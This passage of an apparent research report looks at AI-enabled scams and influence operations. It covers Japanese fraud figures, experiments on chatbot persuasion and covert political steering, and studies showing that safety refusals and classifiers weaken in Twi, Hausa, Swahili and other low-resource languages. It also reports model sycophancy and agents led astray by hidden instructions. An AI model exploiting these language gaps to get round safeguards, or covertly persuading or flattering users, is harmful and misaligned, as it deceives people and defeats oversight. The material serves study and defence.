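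The next month, requests to a Japanese information technology agency for advice about fake virus warnings fell sharply to 85. If the arrests caused the drop, trained and organized people were harder to replace than translation, which anyone could still get from a chatbot. The case does not show that the group needed AI to attack Japan. For 2025 as a whole, police recorded 30% fewer support scams than in 2024, but losses rose 40% to about 1.4 billion yen.

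警察庁 also relays a warning from the Japan Cybercrime Control Center about fake text messages whose wording seemed to come from generative AI. In a domestic case, Osaka police arrested a 36-year-old man and others over a fake shopping site that the group had modified with generative AI. They used AI to help build a website rather than to cross a language barrier, and a police total for "AI-assisted fraud" would mix the two uses. The police say phishing has become harder to resist because criminals capture a victim's one-time code and use it on the real bank's site while it is still valid.

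In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui had language models write realistic phishing emails in Japanese, then measured how well multilingual and Japanese-specific detection software recognized them. Most detection research concerns English, which they warn leaves speakers of other languages more exposed. They did not test the emails on people, however. An email that gets past a filter may still fail to deceive its reader, and a filter may react to features that no reader would notice.

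### Frauds that need a Japanese speaker

Frauds that require weeks of conversation involve larger sums. Losses in Japan from investment and romance fraud on social media rose by 43.6% in 2025, to about 183 billion yen (roughly $1.2 billion). Losses almost doubled, to 141 billion yen, in a separate police category that covers other frauds by strangers, often by telephone. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports that losses from internet-enabled fraud reached 176 billion yen in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier.

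AI translation is a more plausible cause here than in phishing. The Chinese-speaking romance scammers in Cambodia were having this kind of conversation in Japanese. Japanese police also traced money from several investment and romance frauds to cryptocurrency accounts in Nigerian names, which led to arrests in Nigeria. Foreign groups evidently reach Japanese victims, but the totals do not separate cases that involved AI from those that didn't, or foreign scammers from Japanese ones.

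Many of the offenders are Japanese speakers. Criminal groups in Japan recruit on social media with offers of quick, easy money, and some people who travelled abroad at the invitation of an online acquaintance ended up working in fraud. The groups probably would not recruit these people if software could run the scams alone.

Some of the work also requires speaking to victims. From autumn 2024, criminals called Japanese companies, posing as their banks. They asked for an employee's email address, sent a link to a fake banking site and talked the employee through logging in. Often the call began with a recorded announcement before a person took over. The police recorded no losses from this method between May and October 2025, then a new surge in November, in which one company lost more than 400 million yen. The difficulty of Japanese did not change during that time, so something else must explain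 the pause, such as a change of staff or targets.

### Advertisements, bank accounts and forced labour

OpenAI judged that targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement in "Date Bait". Advertising systems can already target users who live in Indonesia and like golf, so the scammers could find a suitable audience without understanding it. A group very likely in Nigeria asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media advertisements to reach wealthy people in Latin America, and on hiding its own location. OpenAI's judgement about "Date Bait" is reasonable, but it rests on a partial view of the scam, and OpenAI warned that its evidence was too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

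Scammers also need a way to move the money out of the country. "Date Bait" took bank transfers and payments from digital wallets, and "False Witness" asked for cryptocurrency. In Japan, victims of investment and romance fraud on social media sent about 127 billion yen by bank transfer in 2025, roughly 80% of it through online banking. The National Police Agency (警察庁) says that customers can easily raise their daily limit online and that other people are less likely to notice the transfer. At a branch, a clerk might ask an elderly customer who the recipient is.

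Criminals who use a language model to write polite requests for payment still need a working account in a Japanese name to receive the money, and they can buy one. In October 2025, Japanese police arrested seven people from a group that had bought bank and cryptocurrency accounts from their owners and sold them to several fraud gangs.

Cheap labour may matter as much as any of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that likely worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the first lead. The network's members switched between romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets. Their messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and taken thousands of dollars from some of them,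 but, as with "Date Bait", OpenAI could not verify this.

Some users in the network kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. They translated discussions about work permits and expired visas, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the records fit many public reports of gangs in Southeast Asia that promise people honest jobs, then trap them with debts and threats. Some of the people who typed the scammers' prompts may therefore have been victims themselves.

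Translation could change how such gangs use their workers. A gang that wants to defraud Japanese people would otherwise have to find Japanese speakers, by recruitment or deception. With translation, a manager can move a Chinese speaker from American targets to Japanese ones in an afternoon. This would make it easier to start targeting a new country even if the messages were no more persuasive than a native speaker's. Gangs could also use any captive worker, whatever languages that person speaks.

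If models could handle whole conversations, gangs might need fewer captives, but in these cases the gangs still needed people to chat. "Date Bait" used human staff alongside its chatbot. The Poipet network had ChatGPT but was still advertising for "chatters" and promising them flights, meals and housing.

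## Experiments on AI persuasion in different countries

Campaigns and scams are poor evidence of the effect of a message's wording, because the operator also chooses who sees the message, which account sends it and when. Experimenters can isolate the message's effect by randomly assigning who receives it. Several teams have tested AI persuasion this way, two of them in three countries each. They mainly tested whether AI changes people's minds at all, so their results are only indirect evidence about localization.

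Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) describes an early experiment with GPT-3, the obsolete model that DCWeekly apparently relied on. The researchers collected claims that known propagandists had promoted, such as that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. About a quarter of the people who read only the claims agreed with them, compared with 47% of those who read articles by human propagandists and 43% of those who read GPT-3's articles on the same subjects. When people edited GPT-3's prompts and threw out articles that missed the point, agreement rose to nearly 53%. Even a weak model could therefore do most of a propagandist's writing, which saves money whether or not the text is more convincing. Josh Goldstein, one of the researchers, cautioned that many people know little about such foreign policy questions, and that AI might move opinions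 less in a two-party election.

### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied elections, using conversations instead of articles. Participants first rated their preference between the two main candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them (half of the Americans chose a personal quality instead) and explained why. The researchers gave a model these answers and told it to win the participant over to a randomly chosen candidate. After a short chat (about eight minutes for the Americans), participants rated the candidates again.

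The election experiments did not include a neutral chat for comparison, so their main result is the gap between people who talked to an AI supporting one candidate and people who talked to an AI supporting the other.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris and Trump | Carney and Poilievre | Trzaskowski and Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Language of the published sample replies | English | English | Polish |
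| Gap between the opposing AIs, in points | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Gap when the AIs avoided facts | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Each AI produced roughly half of the gap. In Poland, for instance, each moved people about five points towards the candidate it supported. Stated votes shifted too. The share of Poles who said they would vote for Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, was 9.5 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the AI supporting him than among those who had talked to the one supporting Nawrocki. Even half of that is large compared with the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice, which Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put at less than one percentage point.

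Lin and colleagues contacted the Americans again more than a month later, and 84% of them replied. About a third of each person's original change in preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their old view. These estimates track individuals, and someone who moved towards Harris after the chat may have stayed there for other reasons. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. The gap between them had shrunk to about three-quarters of a point, too little to distinguish from zero, but the test was weak because there were fewer people and the effect was smaller. The researchers did not follow up the Canadians or the Poles, so we don't know whether the larger effects in those countries lasted.

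Participants knew they were talking to an AI, not a local voter, so the experiments can show how convincing its text was, but not whether it could have passed as a local person's. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That seems to overstate what the Americans knew, since the researchers told them beforehand that the AI was neutral and explained its instructions in the debriefing.

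### Why the Polish result does not show an effect of localization

The gap in Poland was more than three times the gap in the United States and practically the same as the gap in Canada. The Polish participants read Polish, but the Canadian sample replies are in English, like the American ones, so the larger gap in Poland doesn't show that the models persuaded Poles by sounding Polish.

The American race is the more likely explanation. By 2024 nearly every American voter had an opinion of Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues' statistical model explains 94% of the variation in Americans' final preferences, and starting preferences account for almost all of that. The model explains about 80% of the variation in Canada and 79% in Poland. Mark Carney had been prime minister for only a few weeks when Canadians voted, and Karol Nawrocki was a historian running in his first national election. Voters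 had more to learn about both of them than about Trump.

Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs, shows how much the subject matters even when country and language stay the same. Among 193 people without a strong view, those who talked to an AI in favour of the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to an AI against it, almost eight times the gap in the presidential experiment. Part of the difference between the experiments comes from leaving out people with strong views, but strong opponents who talked to the AI in favour also ended up about 15 points more supportive than those who had a control chat.

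The designs also differed. Only the American experiment included conversations about a candidate's personality, which worked less well than conversations about policy. Counting only the policy conversations raises the American gap to about 3.8 points, which explains a little of the difference from Poland. The Canadian and Polish experiments also took place months later and used a different set of models. In Poland, the Chinese model DeepSeek produced a larger gap than OpenAI's model (11.3 points against 7.6), though that could be chance. A foreign operator evidently would not need an American company's model to write persuasive Polish.

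Some of the Polish replies did not sound much like something a Polish person would say. One AI told a participant, "Your 89/100 chance of voting shows that you understand" the importance of the choice, repeating a survey answer from its instructions. This AI was in a group that received no detailed advice on how to persuade. Such awkwardness apparently did not ruin the effect, since the group still produced a gap of about eight points, not significantly smaller than the standard version's.

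Above all, Lin and colleagues had no comparison group of Poles who read a stiff translation of an argument written for another audience. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the Polish conversations worked because they suited Polish readers or would have worked nearly as well if they hadn't.

### Facts and local knowledge

The researchers told some of the AIs to keep their arguments general and use no evidence, which cut the gap by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki AI moved Nawrocki's supporters about three points towards his opponent.

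That instruction removed local references along with the evidence. One Canadian reply compared Carney to an experienced ship's captain and a skilled gardener. With the names changed, it could support a candidate in almost any country. A Polish AI that could use facts cited Trzaskowski's record as mayor of Warsaw, his support for EU membership and a controversy about Nawrocki and housing. These points are evidence but also show knowledge of Polish politics, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of evidence from that of local knowledge.

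A foreign operator would want to separate the effect of facts from that of idiom and tone, because a literal translation preserves facts. An argument about transport in Warsaw is still about Warsaw when the Polish is clumsy. If most of the persuasive effect comes from the facts, idiom and tone may add little, and the operator mainly needs to know which facts matter to the audience.

The "facts" that AIs use to persuade voters may be false. In all three countries, AIs promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than AIs promoting their opponents, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. But "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model used for its local knowledge can also get local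 details wrong, and readers who know the place may notice.

British experiments with newer models also suggest that information is the main source of AI's persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI and human persuaders argued about British policy with British participants. The human persuaders included a representative sample of people living in Britain, who could presumably sound local without difficulty. This group moved opinions by 4.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them by 8.2 points more than that. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance, did better than this group but worse than the AI.

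The AI answered almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Being a local evidently mattered less than producing many relevant claims quickly. Speed and volume would not help an operator whose text was so odd that people stopped reading it, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such text.

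The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. In the earlier experiment with advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, no text raised significantly more than another. The difference may come from conversation, since readers of an advertisement can't get a reply to their objections. But the charities, the models and the method of asking also differed.

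### Tailoring to a person and tailoring to a culture

A persuader can tailor a message to one reader, using information such as her age, how she votes or her worry about hospital waiting lists, or to a culture, using what she shares with millions of others. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) calls both microtargeting and states the assumption behind them, that different people respond differently to the same message. If everyone responds alike, a persuader does best to send everyone the strongest message.

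The largest test of AI personalization is a British study published in *Science* in 2025, in which Kobi Hackenburg and others had nearly 77,000 people discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Personalization had only a small effect, and the amount of factual information in the replies mattered more, as Akbulut and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. The most persuasive configuration moved opinions by an average of 16 points. It included personalization, but it also used every other technique the researchers had, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed.

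Smaller studies have mostly had similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages for individual users and found that these were not significantly more persuasive than untargeted ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that customized messages about American political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

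Lin and colleagues also tested personalization in Poland, by telling some AIs to ignore the information they had about the participant. The gap was 8.4 points without personalization and 9.9 with it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the test was imprecise. Personalization could have widened the gap by as much as six points or narrowed it by nearly three. Personalization may also have increased intended turnout. The AI arguing for Trzaskowski made his supporters more likely to say they would vote, but only when it personalized its replies. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such pattern.

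In all of these studies, the untailored messages still suited the reader's country. A British message that is the same for nurses and farmers can still mention the National Health Service, give sums in pounds and assume the reader knows who the Chancellor is. The small effect of personalization is therefore the effect of adding personal details to a message that already fits the country. It does not measure how much less persuasive a message is when it fits a different country.

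That loss could be larger, because an untailored British argument may address priorities the reader doesn't share, but an American argument about the cost of health insurance would puzzle many British readers. It could also be small, since meta-analyses of messages that people adapted to a culture found modest average gains, and readers may forgive a foreign example if the point is good.

### One model in Britain, the United States and India

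Akbulut and colleagues kept their method more constant across countries than Lin and colleagues did. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first rated a belief from 0 to 100. They then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

- **Cards.** The control group turned over cards with information that favoured one side.
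- **A hidden goal.** The model argued for one side without revealing that it had a goal. Its instructions forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **A hidden goal and manipulation.** The model also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.

Each chat lasted at least five turns. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a chat with a partisan AI adds to reading partisan information. Participants then rated the belief again and decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money. A fraudster or a campaigner would care more about those decisions than about a rating.

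The results differed significantly between the countries, and the researchers warn that findings from one region may not hold in another. A developer who tests a model only on Americans therefore cannot assume it will affect Indians the same way. The difference could have many causes. People who do paid tasks online may be less typical of the population in India than in Britain. The same investment decision may matter more to someone with less money, and people in the three countries have different experience with chatbots and doctors.

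Knowing whether the Indian participants chatted in English or Hindi would not be enough to separate the effect of language from the other differences between Indian and British participants. The three groups differed in the cards and the model's instructions, and Indians were not randomly assigned to a language.

### The same chatbot under an American and a Chinese name

Operators also localize content to hide where they come from. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested the effect of stating the origin openly. In the experiment, 403 American adults were introduced to a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over three rounds, the chatbot argued against the participant's view on one of two questions: whether national security requires some government surveillance,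 or whether social media makes people stupid.

Participants changed their minds substantially, and the label made no detectable difference to how much they did so or to how often they conceded a point or argued back. Before the conversation, those with the "Chinese" chatbot trusted its intentions less, though they expected it to be just as capable. The researchers had excluded 40 people who could not correctly recall what they had read, so inattention to the label is unlikely to explain the result. However, with about 200 people per label, the study could have missed a small effect.

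Liu and colleagues conclude that labelling an AI's origin may do little to protect people against foreign influence. If they are right, hiding a foreign origin does not make an argument much more convincing to someone already listening to it. That would weaken one common explanation of why localized propaganda works.

Covert operations differ from this experiment, however, because ZhengheAI was openly a Chinese product. Someone who discovers that the worried local mother she has been talking to works for a foreign government learns that the person lied to her, and may discount everything that person wrote. Both chatbots also wrote the same fluent English, so the experiment tested the effect of a foreign name, not of foreign-sounding prose. Neither question pitted American interests directly against Chinese ones, and an argument about Taiwan might have provoked more suspicion.

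Participants had also agreed to finish the conversation. On social media, an account openly run by a foreign government may attract no readers, and the platform may remove a covert one if it identifies it. Concealment may therefore help operators more by keeping their accounts online and retaining readers than by making each argument stronger.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave people a topic and a reason to stay. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions of the chatbot.

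For the next eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other users had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
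|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point shift could easily be zero. The chatbot usually had no opportunity to persuade. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject. This was so even though the researchers tried to create openings halfway through the study by adding economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. They had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. Other political subjects would have been harder to introduce.

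Rarity is only part of the explanation. For users who received at least one such argument, the estimated effect was still only about 0.07 standard deviations, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings did not change their minds more. The hidden remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some hidden remarks were weeks old by the time of measurement. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among users who had given the chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours. Those users were not a random group, but fading over time probably explains some of the difference.

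Subtle steering worked better when people had to discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, users were paid to talk about social media with a chatbot that either quietly favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

The open conversation persuaded participants even though they rated its persuasive intent far higher than that of a chat about autumn. The hidden version made users slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. A company that secretly steered its users this way could lose some of them and gain very little.

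The result fits the poor reach of most of the Russian and Chinese propaganda campaigns, which had to get the attention of people who were doing something else. Scammers are in a better position, because a man who answers an advertisement for a dating agency wants a conversation and may continue it for weeks. "Date Bait" could therefore get, without paying for it, the kind of attention that made the open conversation so effective. This is a reason not to infer from the field experiment that AI persuasion is harmless in fraud. It does not mean an AI can persuade 21% of people to hand over their savings, since people can agree with a policy without having to give up any money.

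### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a literal translation of an argument with a localized version of it in groups drawn at random from the same population. Lin and colleagues changed the language only when they also changed the country and the candidates. Liu and colleagues changed the chatbot's supposed nationality but kept its English the same. The personalization studies changed how well a message fitted the individual, within a single culture.

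Tenzer and colleagues' study of Japanese office emails comes closest, since the same readers rated plain and localized translations and were slightly more willing to comply with the most localized ones. But agreeing in principle to an employee's polite request is very different from changing one's vote or sending money to a stranger.

The existing results suggest that localization adds little when people read attentively. Facts accounted for most of the persuasion in Canada and Poland, personal tailoring added little, and a chatbot persuaded Americans just as much when they believed it was Chinese. Each of these findings is about something slightly different from localization, so together they support only a guess.

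Localization could have a larger effect on whether people read the message at all. A voter in Kraków can scroll past a stiff, foreign-sounding paragraph in her feed. Most of these experiments would miss this effect because participants paid to finish a conversation will usually read to the end.

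## Safety tests in African and other non-English languages

If a commercial model refuses a request it classifies as harmful, the operator doesn't get its help, so refusal is one of a developer's main safeguards. Developers have trained and tested refusal mostly in English. It may work less well in low-resource languages such as Twi, which have little digital text for training and testing models.

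Suppose a fraudster abroad wants a text message that seems to come from a bank in Kumasi, a Ghanaian city where most people speak Twi. If he writes his request in Twi, the model may not recognize it as harmful. If he writes it in English, the model may interpret it correctly but apply its safeguards less reliably because the message will be in Twi. The software or person checking the finished message may also miss a problem that people in Kumasi would notice. Each of these weaknesses can occur without the others, and most published tests examine only requests written in languages other than English.

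### Literal and localized versions of the same question

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They started from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a responsible model should refuse. They made a literal translation into each language with Google Translate, which native speakers on the research team corrected. The same speakers then rewrote each question as people in their community would naturally put it, keeping the harmful intent, and checked one another's work.

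Some of the changes were small. In a Swahili question about opening a fake bank account, for example, the literal version uses *bandia* for "fake" and the localized version uses *feki*, a loanword from English. The persuasion experiments did not compare literal and localized versions in this way. However, this comparison tests language models, so it shows how localization affects safeguards rather than people.

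### How the researchers measured the refusal signal

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in space. Oppong and colleagues found the average point for harmful English prompts and the average point for harmless ones, then drew an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Earlier research had linked this direction to refusal, so the arrow serves as the model's English refusal signal. They drew a similar arrow for each African language and calculated how much of the English signal it contained:

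retained signal (%) = 100 × (E · T) / (E · E)

E is the English arrow and T is the arrow for the other language. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A score of 100 means that harmful prompts in the other language move the model as far in the refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they do not move it in that direction, and a negative score means they move it in the opposite direction.

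The researchers measured this in three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The table gives the percentage retained at a middle layer, first for the literal version and then for the localized one.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
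| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Eleven of the twelve pairs of language and model kept less than 10% of the English signal; the exception was Swahili in Llama. Localizing the questions lowered the score in ten pairs, but never by much more than three points, whereas switching from English to an African language lowered it by more than 70 points in every pair.

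The scores may exaggerate the loss. The harmless prompts came from different collections in different languages, so an arrow could partly reflect differences in topic or format. The researchers also had no comparison language with moderate resources and proper safety training, because they knew of none that models of this size supported. These models also break Amharic script into many small fragments, which may distort the Amharic measurement regardless of safety training.

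### Weak signals and actual answers

Oppong and colleagues checked whether a weak signal meant that the models did what they were asked, which would be alarming. They calculated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *Samahani*. The average probability was 1.05% for literal questions and 1.15% for localized ones. They conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases.

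That conclusion is too strong, because a model can decline without using a standard refusal. When asked about the fake bank account, Llama replied in Swahili that it could not open accounts, and the team counted this as showing concern for safety. The researchers also give no matching figure for English. The signal did not predict which languages would get the most standard refusals. Hausa kept less than 1% of the signal in every model, but its literal questions had a 3.6% chance of a standard refusal, compared with about 0.2% for the other three languages.

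Native speakers also read the answers, and many of the answers neither refused nor helped. One model answered a Twi question with invented Bible verses. Another replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof, a language of Senegal. Mistral declined in English to find a buyer for stolen goods but agreed in Swahili, though its list of buyers began with the single word "goods". The researchers present this as a case where the model clearly understood the request and failed only to refuse it, but in their note beside the example they credit the model with "limited understanding".

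*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a more direct test of the same Llama model. The researchers gave it 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A safety classifier labelled none of the English answers unsafe, but it labelled 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages unsafe (9.3%). The difference is unlikely to be chance. In Swahili the rate was 10.7%, so Llama's answers were apparently safe about 89% of the time, even though it kept only 27% of the English signal in that language. Some of the safe answers may have been nonsense, and the classifier may have missed some unsafe ones. Still, losing about three-quarters of the signal evidently does not make a model comply with three-quarters of harmful requests. Oppong and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational.

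### Larger models

In the best-known result on this subject, from 2023, harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages (cited in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). The result is now out of date, as OpenAI has replaced that model many times since.

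Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested a more recent model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four languages of West Africa. It refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. (Faruna defines a score for the share of English refusals lost. By that definition Igala lost 61%, but the paper gives 55%, which is the plain difference in percentage points.)

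These figures probably overstate the effect of language. The English requests were blunt, while the others came in culturally familiar settings such as history or folklore, so the requests differed in framing as well as language. The software that counted refusals looked mainly for English phrases, so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The test used only 14 requests per language, all written by one person. Still, in each of the four languages, Faruna documents one harmful answer that the model did not give in English, so the problem is real, but its size is uncertain.

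*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run jointly by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and other countries. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

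The amount of text available in a language did not fully explain the results. When prompts tried to override the models' instructions, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Swahili, but this also happened in Japanese and Korean, which have far more text online. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the other languages. The tests date from early 2025, and newer models are now well ahead of the ones tested.

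Developers report progress with newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests to commit fraud as an agent, and refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal of any recent model. These overall results make it less likely that the 2023 weakness survives unchanged, but a model can have a good average and still perform badly in Hausa.

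### Models that agree too readily

Language can also weaken protection for someone who has received a scam message. People often ask chatbots whether an offer is genuine, and those who already believe it is may say so. A sycophantic model tends to agree with them whether or not they are right.

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models for sycophancy in 38 languages and on 33 topics. For each prompt they prepared two replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated which was more probable under the model. For Mistral 7B, the agreeable reply was more probable 28% of the time in high-resource languages such as Spanish, 53% in low-resource ones such as Tamil, and 57% in languages almost absent from such models' later training, such as Khmer. The other models were also most sycophantic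 in that last group. The increase was about as large for illegal activities and drugs as for technology and entertainment.

A model that understood nothing would choose between two replies roughly at random, so agreement rates near 50% may reflect incomprehension rather than a tendency to agree with the user. Incomprehension is a less likely explanation on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, where several models preferred agreement more than 70% of the time. Either way, a worried saver who writes in Khmer would be unwise to rely on one of these models for a second opinion.

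### Tests of fraud, but not of propaganda

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later joint exercise by the government institutes that did cover fraud. The institutes tested two models in nine languages as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. About half of the 156 tasks concerned fraud, and Kenya's institute wrote ten of these, including tasks on phishing and impersonation. The tools only simulated real actions.

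The agents passed about 35% of the fraud tasks, but not every failure involved committing fraud. Some tasks were harmless jobs with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and an agent also failed if it refused the honest job. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but this lead came from one of the two models, and there was no consistent pattern by language. With so few tasks and a single run per model and language, the exercise could easily have missed a moderate difference between languages.

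Other tests are less similar to the cases of foreign persuasion. Faruna's requests were about violence and poisoning. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, in 11 categories that include radicalization and illegal acts but not fraud or political propaganda as such. Oppong and colleagues included at least one question about fraud but report their results by language and model, not by type of harm. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

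None of these tests gives a separate refusal rate for covert political propaganda. That rate would be hard to measure because a request for propaganda can look exactly like an honest one.

### Why foreign operators may not need a weak language

The operators in OpenAI's cases mostly prompted in Russian, Chinese or English, languages that models understand well. They wanted text in the audience's language but did not need to write their requests in it. If a model refuses less often in Twi, a Russian operator can take advantage of that only by writing the request in Twi, which requires a Twi speaker or another translation tool.

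The small models that refused least reliably in Twi also wrote it worst, so a scammer might get a poor result, such as an invented Bible verse that would be no use in a bank scam. The danger would grow if models became fluent in a language before developers extended safety training to it. That seems possible, because ordinary text can teach a model to write Twi without teaching it what to refuse.

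For now, the weakness may harm the language's own speakers more than it helps foreigners. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe, an error that could hurt people without anyone intending harm.

Foreign operators would benefit more if models were less careful when answering English requests in Twi. To test whether they are, a researcher would keep the request in English and change only the language of the answer. The studies above changed the language of the request and did not always control the language of the answer. In one part of the institutes' test in Japanese, 62% of the outputs were in English.

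### Harm that classifiers and reviewers miss

A foreign operator can prompt in any language, but the finished text has to be in the audience's language. Weak checks on that text could therefore help him even if refusals worked perfectly. The joint tests offer some evidence about such checks, because the institutes compared human reviewers with a language model acting as judge.

In one set of 800 Japanese answers, human reviewers found 111 unacceptable, but the AI judge had passed 59 of those. It never rejected an answer that the humans accepted. The most common mistake across languages was approving an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In Swahili, the judge failed to recognize a refusal that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"). In the later exercise with agents, two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the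 judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

Localized wording may make this worse. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, other researchers found in 2026 that safety classifiers built around English became much less accurate once prompts were fully localized to African languages. If so, localization affects the classifiers that check prompts more than it affected the refusal signal in Oppong and colleagues' study.

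Human reviewers need more than fluency in the language. Vij and colleagues describe a Canadian team that wrote Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged them by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test copyright violation with a poem by T. S. Eliot, whose work was already out of copyright in Canada. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

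### Native-language training and its side effects

The most direct remedy is to train models and classifiers on examples from the languages they serve. Lemofouet and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, list some large gains:

- **Southeast Asia.** SEALGuard, a classifier trained on local and translated prompts, blocked harmful requests 48% more successfully than a widely used classifier built around English.
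- **Singapore.** Safety training in Singlish, the local variety of English, cut toxic output by 99%. A separate classifier that included local slang and categories of harm beat commercial moderation services across 17 tests, and adding crudely translated training data made it worse.
- **Hindi.** Forty thousand carefully filtered examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, or better.

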